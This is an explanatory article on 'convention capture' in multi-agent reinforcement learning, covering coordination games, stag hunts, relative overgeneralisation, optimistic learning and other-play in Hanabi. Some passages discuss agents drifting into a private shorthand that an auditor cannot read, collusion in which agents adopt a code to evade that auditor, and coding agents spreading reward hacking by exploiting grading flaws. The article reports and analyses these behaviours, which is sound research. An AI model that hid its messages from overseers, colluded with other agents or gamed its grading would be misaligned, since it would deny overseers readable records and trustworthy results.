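# Convention capture in multi-agent learning

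## What is convention capture?

Convention capture happens when a group of artificial agents keeps a shared way of behaving because it makes them compatible with one another, even though an available alternative would better serve the people who built them. The term has no settled literature of its own and covers findings that researchers have published under other names, in work on agents that train together, machine languages that drift away from human ones, the enforcement of norms, collective bias in groups of language models, and the spread of cheating among AI agents.

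In this field, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. A learning agent also changes how it chooses based on experience. Much of the research uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the designers assign a number, called the training reward, to what happens, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to increase it. The designers' objective is everything they want from the system, including aims the reward leaves out. For example, a team training warehouse robots might want staff to be able to guess where a robot will turn next, but reward only the number of parcels moved per hour.

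When several agents learn at once, each one's reward depends on what the others do, and the others keep changing. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the emergence of social conventions*, traced the difficulty to the fact that while one agent adapts to the agents it has met, those agents adapt in the same way. Co-adaptation occurs when two agents adjust to each other so closely that each becomes part of what the other's reward depends on. It is routine in self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself or with partners that learn alongside it. Researchers can check for co-adaptation with cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. Nothing in self-play ties the agents to the habits of anyone outside their run. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, gave the example of self-driving cars that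 learn in simulation to avoid crashing into each other, and then enter a society that drives on the other side of the road.

Driving is a coordination game, meaning that agents gain by matching their choices and more than one match is stable. In the simple version that Shoham and Tennenholtz simulated, two agents each pick one of two options, and each receives 1 if they agree and −1 if they do not. Either agreement is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can do better by changing only its own choice. Both agreements have the same payoffs, so the agents have no payoff-based reason to prefer one to the other.

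### Lewis's account of convention

The philosopher David Lewis built his theory of convention on games of this kind. His book *Convention* (1969) answered W. V. Quine's argument that language cannot rest on convention because conventions are agreements and agreements require a language. Lewis denied that a convention needs an agreement. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis* describes his view, people can stumble into a regularity, and it can persist simply because that is in everyone's interest.

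The definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives in full, concerns a population whose members keep meeting the same sort of situation. A regularity R in their behaviour is a convention if and only if five things are true, and are also common knowledge (roughly, everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on):

1. Everyone follows R.
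2. Everyone expects the others to follow R.
3. Everyone ranks the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way.
4. Everyone prefers universal conformity to R, so long as no more than one person departs from it.
5. Everyone would have the same preference about some other regularity, R′, if the population followed that one, and nobody can follow both at once.

American drivers keep to the right and expect each other to. Few of them care which side it is, but they all want to avoid collisions, so each wants everyone to keep right because the others already do. The convention is arbitrary because each would want the left if the country had settled on that instead. The same is true of AI drivers. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles, which say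 to pull over to the right, and another on Indian rules, which say left. On the same simulated road, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

Lewis wrote about people who reason, and parts of his definition fit learning programs badly. An agent that has learned to increase its reward by trial and error may have no beliefs about what other agents know. Lewis later loosened his conditions. He first allowed exceptions ("almost everyone"), and in 1975 he replaced the shared ranking of outcomes with the weaker condition that each member has a reason to conform when it believes the others do. Tyler Burge objected that participants need not know of an alternative, since an isolated people may believe theirs is the only possible language and still speak it by convention. Experiments support the looser reading. *Model-free conventions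 in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020) reports conventions among 24 agents that learned only by something like habit, without planning or knowing the rules of their game.

A convention is a regularity of behaviour that each agent has reason to follow as long as the others follow it, although another regularity could have served the same purpose. Current usage in machine learning is similar. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) uses the word for collections of mutually compatible strategies, and measures compatibility only by the reward agents earn together, which is high when they share a convention and low when they don't.

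A norm is broader than a convention. It is a shared standard of behaviour, and groups uphold some norms by punishing those who break them. *Ali Baba and the Thief, Convention Emergence in Games* (2017) adopts Cristina Bicchieri's distinction between conventions and social norms. People follow a convention if they believe that most others follow it, but to follow a social norm they must also believe that most others think they ought to. A convention in Lewis's sense does not need enforcement; drivers, for example, keep to the same side of the road as everyone else to avoid hitting oncoming traffic.

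Lewis's account allows a member of the group to prefer that everyone keep following the present convention rather than that one person break it, and still wish that everybody followed a different one. Köster and colleagues give the example of a social media app that fills up with advertisements but keeps its users because the other users are there.

### Three tests

A convention has captured a group of agents if three conditions hold. First, following it is each agent's best reply, meaning that no other choice would earn that agent more given what the others are doing. Second, an available alternative would serve the designers better. Third, the agents keep following the convention because an agent that switched alone would no longer match the others.

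The training reward determines which action is the best reply, because the learning algorithm responds to nothing else. Whether the convention is worse for the designers depends on their objective, which the reward may not reflect. An alternative is "available" if the agents can carry it out and it would persist once they had all adopted it, as Lewis's fifth condition requires of R′.

This rules out the prisoner's dilemma, which can look similar. In Shoham and Tennenholtz's version, two agents earn 1 each by cooperating and −2 each by defecting, while a lone defector earns 3 and its partner −3. When both defect, each is making a best reply, though both would be better off cooperating. But cooperation would not hold, because an agent does better by defecting whatever its partner does. In a captured group, by contrast, an agent would change its behaviour if its partners changed theirs.

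### A worked example

Suppose two agents do a job together by sending each other messages. They can write in plain English or in a private shorthand that developed between them during training. (This kind of movement away from the human language agents started with is called language drift.) Each agent earns 7 if both use English and 9 if both use the shorthand, which is quicker. If one uses English and the other shorthand, the job fails and both get nothing.

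| | Partner uses English | Partner uses shorthand |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent uses English** | 7, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent uses shorthand** | 0, 0 | 9, 9 |

The designers want the job done and want an auditor to be able to read the messages. They would value this readability at 5 on the same scale, but they left it out of the training reward. English is therefore worth 7 + 5 = 12 to them, and shorthand is worth 9.

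Suppose the agents have settled on shorthand. An agent that switched back to English alone would drop from 9 to 0, so shorthand is its best reply. English is available, since both agents can write it and it would be stable if both did, and the designers would be better off by 3. Each agent keeps using shorthand because its partner does. If its partner switched to English, the agent would do best to follow, for 7 instead of 0. All three tests are met, while the training reward is at its maximum. This result depends on the designers valuing readable messages at 5. If they valued them at less than 2, shorthand would be the better convention for them too, and there would be no capture.

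The second agent seems to make convention capture more than the familiar single-agent problem of a badly chosen reward, because the convention can survive after the reward is fixed. Suppose the designers notice their omission and give one agent a 5-point bonus whenever it writes English, whether or not the job succeeds. That agent now gets 5 points for writing English alone but still gets 9 for shorthand, so it keeps using shorthand. If both agents are offered the bonus, each gets 12 points when both write English, 9 when both use shorthand, and only 5 for writing English alone. The reward now matches the designers' objective, but the old convention is still stable because neither agent gains by switching first.

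### Three routes to a bad shared habit

In the example, the reward left out something the designers wanted. Shoham and Tennenholtz noted in 1997 that a system may have design goals that the agents' payoffs do not reflect, though they went on to study rules that serve the agents' own goals. This route to convention capture is the hardest to notice from the training run alone, because the agents are doing as well as the reward allows.

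After the repair, the example shows a different route, in which the reward is right but the group is stuck on a stable outcome that gives every agent less reward than another would. The berry-growing world of Köster and colleagues is almost a textbook case. Their agents plant and eat berries of several colours. Each agent gets a reward of 2 for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other, and berries ripen faster the more of that colour there are, so the group does best by growing a single colour. When the researchers started a population in a field that was already all yellow, the agents did not establish red or make much effort to, even when all of them preferred red and would have got twice the reward per berry. The evidence is thin, because the researchers report this result in one sentence and do not plot it. It also does not distinguish agents held in place by their neighbours'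 planting from agents that never tried red for long enough to learn that it was better.

Agents can also end up alike by copying each other, even with no reward for matching. The behaviour they settle on need not be a best reply, as the 2017 simulations of *Ali Baba and the Thief* show. A hundred agents on a grid chose each round whether to be peaceful or to rob. Two peaceful agents kept 1,000 each, two robbers were left with 0, and a robber took a fixed sum from a peaceful neighbour. Each agent then copied its most successful neighbour, unless it had done better itself. With the sum at 800, all 100 runs ended with everyone robbing and earning 0. A single agent that turned peaceful would have kept 200 from each encounter, but none did because they had no peaceful neighbour to copy. With the sum at 400, every run ended with everyone peaceful, although a lone robber would then have made 1,400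 instead of 1,000.

Copying can also leave a group with rules that serve no purpose. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents inferred which norms were in force from one another's behavior and then complied with them. They converged on a stable set of norms without any enforcement, and many of those norms had no function.

Behaviour that spreads in this way may serve the designers badly, but it is not convention capture in the strict sense, because an agent that abandoned it alone would not lose a match with the others. This difference is easy to miss in experiments with language models. In a naming game, randomly paired agents earn a reward for choosing the same name. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that the experimenters set both the goal and the points, so the outcome largely follows from the payoffs. *Causal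 Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes experiments in which matching earned no reward, but coding agents still took up a teammate's reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

### Arbitrary conventions and collusion

Most conventions are arbitrary, which is not a flaw. If left and right are equally safe, a fleet of delivery vehicles that has settled on driving on the left does its designers no harm, however hard the habit would be to change. The same is true of two agents that always call a box "K" when "Q" would have worked as well. These conventions pass the tests about best replies and about leaving alone, but they fail the one about the designers, so they are not capture. That can change even if the agents don't. For example, the fleet's habit becomes a problem when it moves to a country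 that drives on the right.

Collusion is closer to capture and partly overlaps with it. Hammond and colleagues write that collusion usually means secretive cooperation between parties at someone else's expense, as when firms that ought to compete fix their prices. Captured agents need not keep a secret or intend to harm anyone. Their incentives also differ, since a member of a price cartel is usually tempted to undercut the others, whereas an agent that abandons the shorthand alone gets 0. But Hammond and colleagues also extend the term to agents with complementary interests whose cooperation is undesirable because they are jointly misaligned. Under that broader definition, the two shorthand writers might count as colluding.

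Convention capture is easier to distinguish from deliberate collusion, at least in principle. The agents benefit from the shorthand because it is quick. If the auditor learned to read it, they would have no reason to change anything, and the designers would no longer have a complaint. By contrast, agents that had chosen a code to stop the auditor from reading their messages would need a new one.

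## Why do groups settle on a worse convention when a better one would pay everyone more?

The two shorthand writers stayed with a bad convention even after their designers had corrected the reward. Game theorists have studied how groups get into and out of this position, largely through a game called the stag hunt.

### The stag hunt

Two hunters each decide, without consulting the other, whether to go after a stag or a hare. Catching a stag takes both of them. If both hunt stag, each earns 4. A hare hunter earns 3 whatever the other does, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone earns 0.

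| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both matching pairs are Nash equilibria because neither agent gains by switching alone. An agent that switches from stag to hare drops from 4 to 3, and one that switches from hare to stag drops from 3 to 0. The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant, meaning everyone earns more there than at the hare equilibrium.

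Now suppose each agent meets a random member of a large group each round. If a share *p* of the others hunt stag, hunting stag earns 4*p* on average, and hunting hare earns 3. Stag is therefore the better choice only if *p* is more than 75%. In a group where 70% already hunt stag, an agent still earns more from hare (3) than from stag (2.8 on average).

This threshold depends on what an agent loses by deviating alone. An agent loses 1 if it alone leaves the stag equilibrium and 3 if it alone leaves the hare equilibrium, so the required share of stag hunters is 3/(3 + 1). The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten used the same losses to define risk dominance. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) explains that one equilibrium risk-dominates another if the product of the two players' losses from leaving it is larger. The product is 1 × 1 = 1 for stag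 and 3 × 3 = 9 for hare, so hare is risk-dominant. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant action is the one that earns more on average against a partner who chooses each action with equal probability, and here stag would earn 2 and hare 3.

The threshold rises as the penalty for hunting alone grows. The gifting paper uses three versions of the game in which joint hunting earns 2, foraging earns 1, and hunting alone earns −2, −6 or −10. The same calculation gives thresholds of 3/4, 7/8 and 11/12, respectively.

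### Why rare errors favour hare

*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Mailath, Kandori and Rob) and *The Evolution of Conventions* (Peyton Young), both published in January 1993, examine what happens to such a group over a very long time if its members occasionally make mistakes. Young's players know only part of what others did in the past and choose the best reply to that. They don't need the common knowledge that Lewis had built into his definition of convention.

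The explanation depends on how many errors it takes to move a group from one convention to the other. Suppose 100 agents all hunt hare. Each round, every agent chooses the best reply to what the group did in the previous round, but occasionally one errs and does the opposite. If only a few agents hunt stag by mistake, they earn nothing and go back to hare. Stag becomes the best reply only if about 75 agents err at once. If everyone hunts stag instead, about 25 simultaneous errors are enough to make hare the best reply, and the rest of the group follows.

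If each agent errs 10% of the time, independently of the others, 25 or more agents err at once about once in 76,500 rounds, which is enough to move the group from stag to hare. Moving it back takes at least 75 simultaneous errors, which happen less than once in 10⁵² rounds. Over a long enough period, the group therefore spends almost all its time hunting hare, and the imbalance grows as errors become rarer. Game theorists call a convention stochastically stable if its share of the group's time does not approach zero as the error rate does, and hare is the only such convention here.

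Errors can also favour the better convention. Mailath and colleagues also found that the group ends up at the better equilibrium if both actions have the same worst-case payoff. The stag hunt does not meet this condition, because the worst-case payoff is 3 for hare and 0 for stag. In a large group with the repaired shorthand rewards, errors would favour English, because it becomes the best reply once more than a quarter of the others write it.

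The result depends on how errors arise. In the basic model, every agent errs at the same rate, whatever the group is doing. The survey *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) describes an objection by Bergin and Lipman that agents might err more when they are doing badly. In the survey's example, 101 agents need 40 errors to reach the risk-dominant convention and 60 to leave it. If agents in the better convention err with probability ε² instead of ε, the first transition becomes as unlikely as 80 ordinary errors, and the prediction reverses. The prediction for the stag hunt above would stay the same, because 25 errors would count as 50, still fewer than 75.

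A second objection, by Kim and Wong, concerns actions that no sensible agent would choose. Suppose a hunter could also set fire to the woods. This would hurt the arsonist more than any other action, and a hare hunter who met the arsonist would lose 300 more points than a stag hunter would. In a group of 100 hare hunters, one hunter setting a fire by mistake would make stag the best reply for everybody else. Reinforcement-learning agents usually start out with many terrible actions to try, so this objection seems to matter in practice for them.

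The assumption that errors are independent may also be a poor fit for agents trained in self-play. These agents often share a single neural network, so one update can change all of them at once. Seventy-five simultaneous errors might then come from a single update, which could make a group much easier to move, in either direction, than the number of errors suggests.

### Choosing a different learning rule

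Agents can also make errors less often when those errors would lose them more reward. This happens in log-linear learning, where one agent at a time reconsiders its action. With two hunters, a single error is enough to leave either equilibrium, but that error loses the agent 1 unit of reward at stag and 3 at hare. The hunters therefore leave stag more easily, and hare again prevails in the long run.

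*Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) extends such results from one-off games to tasks with many steps. One component of the method learns how much reward each combination of actions will eventually bring, and another treats those estimates as the payoffs of a simple game. In the long run, the agents settle on the equilibria favoured by the second component's learning rule. Log-linear learning therefore has the same weakness as in one-off games, but other rules lead to the outcome with the highest total reward.

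One of those rules labels each agent "content" or "discontent". A discontent agent picks actions at random, while a content one repeats its last action except for rare experiments. After any agent changes its action, each agent becomes content with probability ε^(1−r), where *r* is its reward on a scale from 0 to 1 and ε is a small number. If ε = 0.01 and the stag reward of 4 is scaled to 1, two agents that both choose stag are certain to become content. If both choose hare, each has *r* = 0.75 and becomes content about 32% of the time, so both become content only about 10% of the time. Otherwise, at least one keeps picking actions at random. However, the guarantee holds in the limit as ε approaches 0, and a group with many agents and actions may take a very long time to reach the better convention.

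### History, neighbours and waiting time

Long waiting times are also a problem for the original prediction. At a 10% error rate, a group of 100 stag hunters would switch to hare after some tens of thousands of rounds. At 1%, the expected wait is nearly 10²⁷ rounds, so in practice the group would keep whichever convention it started with, good or bad. Weidenholzer repeats Mailath and colleagues' example of the QWERTY keyboard, which many people regard as inefficient but has far too many users for independent mistakes to replace it.

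The waiting time falls sharply if agents meet only their neighbours. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, found that history largely decides the outcome in large groups with random matching, whereas errors can plausibly decide it when agents interact with small sets of neighbours. If the 100 hunters stand in a ring and each meets only the agents on its left and right, a stag hunter with one neighbour of each kind would average 2 from stag and 3 from hare, so it switches. Two adjacent hare hunters give each other reason to keep hunting hare while their other neighbours switch, and hare spreads around the ring. Even one error can start this if the neighbours react before the erring agent corrects itself. Returning to stag takes at least 50 errors, because they must leave no two hare hunters side by side. The wait for hare therefore depends on the size of a neighbourhood,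 however large the group is.

Weidenholzer also describes arrangements that favour the better convention. If agents can move, they may leave areas where people hunt hare for areas where people hunt stag, until the hare areas are empty. If some agents can't move, both conventions may survive. Imitation can also help. If agents copy whoever earned most instead of working out a best reply, they will copy two stray stag hunters who happen to meet, because that pair earns 4 while everyone else earns at most 3. The robbers in *Ali Baba and the Thief* spread through the same kind of copying, so whether imitation helps depends on which behaviour earns most while the group is still mixed.

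### What learning agents do in stag hunts

Reinforcement learners rarely calculate best replies. Many use policy gradient methods, which shift the probability of each action in the direction that raises expected reward, but the result can still depend on the same threshold. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (2021) gives an example in which two stag hunters earn 4 each, two hare hunters earn 1 each, and in a mixed pair the hare hunter earns 3 and the stag hunter −10. Hunting stag is the better choice only if the partner does so with probability above 11/12. While both agents are below that threshold, the gradient pushes both towards hare. If each agent's starting probability of hunting stag is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, both start below 11/12 in 84% of runs, and all of those runs end at hare. The paper also proves that policy gradient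 has a low chance of reaching stag in certain games of this kind.

Other learners do reach the better convention. In *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Managing Risk in Multi-Agent Systems* (2022), agents moved around a small world where they could hunt a stag or gather plants. Agents trained with any of the baseline methods learned to hunt the stag, and only those trained with the paper's new risk-averse method gathered plants. When the two kinds of agent were paired, the stag hunters kept attacking without help and the stag caught them many times, while their partners stayed safe.

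*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) varied risk aversion directly. In its multi-step stag hunt, the least risk-averse teams earned about 60 and hunted stag, while the most risk-averse earned about 20 and hunted hare. Two comparison methods also converged on stag. When a partner behaved erratically, the hare hunters kept a larger share of their return than the stag hunters did. Designers who expect unreliable partners may therefore prefer hare, in which case settling on it would not be convention capture. But the more robust team can still end up with a lower return, since nearly all of 20 is less than half of 60.

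These experiments show that hare is not inevitable. They also fit the view that the outcome depends on how likely each agent thinks, or has learned, its partner is to cooperate, and on how much the agent loses if cooperation fails.

Changing how agents are rewarded can lower the threshold for choosing the better convention. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) proves that if even one of two agents gives enough weight to its partner's payoff, learning leads to the better equilibrium. In the hunt with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, an agent rewarded with the average of both payoffs does better by hunting stag if its partner hunts stag with a probability above 3/8, instead of 3/4. If this agent hunts hare while its partner hunts stag, its reward is now 1.5 instead of 3, because its partner's payoff of 0 is averaged in.

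### Relative overgeneralisation

Many teams of learning agents share a single reward, and they can still miss the best outcome even though no agent has a selfish reason to play safe. Early in training, agents act more or less at random, and each judges its actions by how well they work with these random partners. An action that succeeds only if everyone takes it will usually fail at this stage, even if it would work well later.

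Researchers call this relative overgeneralisation. *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (Wei, Wicke and colleagues, 2018) defines it as agents preferring a worse equilibrium over the best one because each agent's action in the worse equilibrium does better than its action in the best one when its partners act arbitrarily. It resembles risk dominance, which also depends on how an action does against a random partner, but here the randomness comes from the partners' exploration.

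A standard example is the climbing game. *The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2019) gives a version for any number of agents. Each agent chooses one of three actions, A, B or C. With *n* agents, the team receives *n* if everyone chooses A, 0 if only some do, and *n*/2 if nobody does.

Three agents begin by choosing at random among A, B and C. An agent that picks A receives 3 if both partners also pick A, which happens one time in nine, and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1/3. An agent that picks B or C receives 1.5 if neither partner picks A, which happens four times in nine, and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2/3. At first, A therefore earns half as much on average as B or C, even though it has the highest possible reward.

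The agents respond by choosing A less often, which makes A look worse still:

| Chance that each agent picks A | Average reward for A | Average reward for B or C |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 20% | 0.12 | 0.96 |
| 10% | 0.03 | 1.22 |
| 0% | 0 | 1.50 |

The agents end up earning 1.5 a round when they could have earned 3. By then their estimates are correct, because an agent that tried A alone would get 0. They would have avoided this outcome only if each had started by choosing A more than about 41% of the time. Settling on A is harder for larger teams. When six agents choose at random, A averages about 0.02 and B about 0.40, although the team would earn twice as much if everyone chose A as it would if everyone chose B.

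Learners can miss the best convention even when they see every team member's action. Castellini and colleagues showed neural networks 100,000 randomly chosen combinations of six agents' actions and checked whether the networks learned to rank the combinations correctly. A single network that valued all 729 possible combinations separately did not learn the game in the time allowed. Of the designs that divided the problem up, only one ranked the best combination, "everyone picks A", first. It used a network for every pair of agents and added up their estimates. A design with a network for every group of three gave the same combination a large negative value. The researchers suggest that being badly wrong about this one combination probably reduced the total error across the others.

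Training agents with a shared critic, which receives all their actions and estimates how good those actions are, does not necessarily help either. Wei and colleagues show that MADDPG, a well-known method of this kind, still evaluates an agent's action alongside its partners' actions from stored past experience, so it averages over the partners' mistakes just as an agent learning alone would.

Penalties for failed coordination make groups more likely to settle on a worse convention. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient*, tested three widely used policy gradient methods on a two-agent climbing game with larger payoffs, repeated for 25 rounds. The best possible total was 275, but two of the methods earned 175 and the third 150. In a related game, all three earned the maximum of 250 when there was no penalty for failed coordination, but only 50 when the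 penalty was 25 or more. Two methods designed to explore more widely did no better than the ordinary ones on these games, probably because a partner's exploration makes the best action look bad.

### Learning from the good results

The usual remedy is to make learners optimistic, so that they give more weight to an action's good results than to its bad ones, because their partners' actions may have caused the bad ones. In the three-agent climbing game, an agent that remembered only the best result of each action would value A at 3 and B at 1.5. If all three agents learned this way, they would choose A.

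Zhao and colleagues trace the idea to distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller introduced in 2000. This algorithm raises its estimate of an action after a good result but never lowers it after a bad one, and it finds the best joint outcome if the environment itself is deterministic. Hysteretic Q-learning, from 2007, lowers estimates too, but more slowly than it raises them. Lenient learners ignore many bad results at first and gradually give good and bad results equal weight, by which time their partners should be making fewer mistakes.

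Zhao and colleagues apply the same idea to policy gradients. Normally, an agent makes an action less likely if it turned out worse than expected. Their method treats every such shortfall as zero, so only results that beat expectations change the agent's behaviour. It reached the maximum in the climbing game and at every penalty level in the related game. Across 19 tasks, including the cooking game Overcooked and simulated robots whose joints are controlled by separate agents, it beat strong baselines on 13 and matched them on the rest. It learned more slowly at the start of the robot tasks, which the researchers attribute to the information it discards.

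Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, provide a mathematical account of how much optimism to use. Their formula replaces an action's average reward with

(1/β) log E[exp(β × reward)],

where E means the average over what the partners might do and β sets the degree of optimism. When β is close to 0, this is almost the ordinary average. As β grows, the best results count for more. Applied to the first round of the three-agent climbing game, with β = 1, the formula values A at 1.14 and B at 0.94, and the agents start moving towards A. The order changes at a β of about 0.73; below that, B still looks better. On cooperative benchmarks, their algorithm coordinated more reliably than both ordinary learning and earlier optimistic methods.

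Optimism fails when good results come from luck. Suppose the agents had a fourth action that gave a reward of 10 at random once in a hundred tries and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.1. A learner that applied the formula to every reward it received, again with β = 1, would value this action at 5.4 and prefer it to A. An agent that sees only its own actions and the reward can't tell a partner's mistake from bad luck, so if it ignores low rewards caused by mistakes, it also ignores those caused by bad luck. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that random rewards can mislead their method. The version of Zhang and colleagues' algorithm in which agents learn separately relies on the same joint action always having the same effect.

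Optimism can also inflate a neural network's estimates of future reward, which already tend to be too high. When Zhao and colleagues tested hysteretic Q-learning in Overcooked, the most optimistic setting produced the highest estimates and the worst performance.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that earlier optimistic methods fell short on tasks where relative overgeneralisation was severe. In their alternative, each agent learns which situations could follow its action, samples several, and learns from the most valuable. This method often beat existing ones and otherwise mostly matched them, but it too assumes an environment without randomness. Their proof that it can reach the best joint behaviour also assumes that agents already predict consequences and values perfectly.

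An optimistic learner also has to come across the better outcome before it can learn from it. This is easy at the start of the climbing game, when three agents choosing at random all pick A about once in 27 rounds. Once they have settled on B and choose at random only 10% of the time, they all pick A about once in 27,000 rounds, and six agents would do so about once in 729 million.

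## Why do agents trained together play badly with strangers?

Optimism can help a team find the outcome that earns the most reward. The team may still fail as soon as an agent from another training run replaces a member, because training rewarded the team's members only for working with each other.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a lever game. Two players who cannot communicate each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they score 1 point for any of the first nine or 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they score nothing.

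Two agents that train together soon settle on one of the nine better levers and earn 1 point every time. Chance events early in training determine which lever they settle on. This is called symmetry breaking, because the nine levers are interchangeable and the agents favor one only so that their choices match. A second pair trained separately usually settles on a different lever. When an agent from one pair meets an agent from the other, their levers match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. They would have earned 0.9 by choosing the odd lever, which two strangers can find without having met if both reason that it is the only one of its kind.

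Whether the nine better levers are a bad choice depends on who the agents will play with. Two agents that have settled on one of the nine earn 1 with each other, but an average of 1/9 with strangers that have also settled on one of the nine. If strangers make up more than about 11% of their games, they would earn more with the odd lever, but only if everyone else's agents chose it too. An agent that switched alone would earn 0.

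### Why self-play works in chess

Agents trained by self-play can beat strangers at chess and Go at a superhuman level. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) explains that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum expected result against any opponent, however that opponent learned to play. An equilibrium strategy in a coordination game has no such guarantee. If one agent has learned to play *a* and another to play *b*, each does very well with its own training partner, but they score 0 together.

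An unexpected move by the other player also has opposite effects in competitive and cooperative games. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of each. In the competitive game, an agent expects 3 points against a sensible opponent and gets 7 when the opponent errs. In the cooperative game, it expects 8 points but gets 1 when its partner makes an unexpected move.

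Not every cooperative task has this problem. *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Shih, Sawhney and colleagues, 2021) separates behaviour that a task's rules force on everyone from behaviour that partners settle on together. In the paper's simplest task, two players score by choosing the same rewarded option. When only one option carries a reward, all partners learn to choose it and strangers match, but when two options do, each pair settles on one and strangers may choose different ones.

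### Other-play

Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, changes what the agents maximise. Ordinary self-play looks for

π* = arg max J(π¹, π²).

Here π¹ and π² are the strategies of the two agents, and J is the total reward they can expect when they use those strategies together. "Arg max" means the pair of strategies for which J is highest, and π* is that pair. Other-play looks instead for

π* = arg max E[J(π¹, φ(π²))], with φ drawn at random from Φ.

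Φ is the set of all relabellings that leave the game unchanged, such as swapping two levers that give the same reward. φ is one of these relabellings, and φ(π²) is the second agent's strategy after it is applied. E is the average over all relabellings in Φ, each equally likely.

In the lever game, Φ contains every way of reshuffling the nine equal levers. The odd lever stays fixed because no other lever gives a reward of 0.9. Suppose both agents always choose lever 4. After a random relabelling, the second agent is equally likely to choose any of the nine, so the pair averages 1/9. If both choose the odd lever, the relabelling changes nothing and they earn 0.9. Agents that choose the odd lever half the time and one of the nine otherwise would average only about 0.25. Other-play agents therefore choose the odd lever, which a learning method that maximises only the team's own score would never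 choose. In Hu and colleagues' runs, other-play agents earned 0.9 both in training and with strangers.

In larger games, each agent sees its own random relabelling in every training game. One agent's blue may be the other's red, so a private code that gives blue a special meaning earns no reward.

Hu and colleagues proved that if one designer uses other-play, another cannot do better than by using it too. The proof assumes that the relabelled options differ only in their labels, and the method needs a list of the game's symmetries in advance.

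### Hanabi

The main test of these ideas has been Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. The team builds five stacks, one for each colour, by playing cards in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point per card for a maximum of 25. Three misplayed cards end the game. Players can give hints, each of which points out all of a partner's cards of one colour or one number. Hints are scarce, so good players use conventions that give them more than their literal meaning.

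In 2020, Hu and colleagues started from the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the best learning method for Hanabi. They trained versions with and without other-play, and with and without an extra task of predicting whether each card was safe to play or discard. For each version, they trained 12 agents with different random starting points and network designs.

| Training method | Score with training partner | Average score in cross-play |
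|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Scores with training partners differ by at most 0.16 points, but cross-play scores range from very poor to almost as high as those with training partners. The plain SAD agents had learned the game, but each pair had its own code for hints. For example, one agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while another took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

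Relabelling the colours removes only codes that depend on a particular colour. One agent trained with other-play hinted any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This code works however the colours are shuffled, but a stranger still wouldn't understand it.

Other-play doesn't always help. In *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) found that it lowered cross-play scores with all three learning methods they tried, including SAD, where the average fell from 14.12 to 11.35. They also paired 30 ordinary self-play agents in every combination and estimated how often a new partner would make the same move as the agent's training partner. Pairs scored higher when the moves matched more often, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.91. Co-adaptation would produce this pattern, since much of each agent's skill was specific to its training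 partner.

### Playing with people

Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with the best other-play bot and one with a leading self-play bot, without knowing how either worked. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play bot and lost 45% of games early, compared with 9.15 points and 85% with the self-play bot. Different people played the same 20 shuffled decks with the two bots, and the other-play bot did better on 15 decks and worse on three.

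The self-play bot scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with bots from training runs that differed only in their random starting point, so it did not obviously play badly with others. Those runs had arrived at similar conventions, but people found the conventions hard to follow.

Sister runs may be a better guide to how other engineers' versions of the same method will behave. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) built 11 versions of other-play that differed in details such as network type and learning rate, and tested them on Yokai, another cooperative card game. Agents from different versions averaged 4.85 together, compared with 4.89 for agents from the same version. The test covered only one game and one method, and all its agents were built to the same plan, so the result may not apply to play with people.

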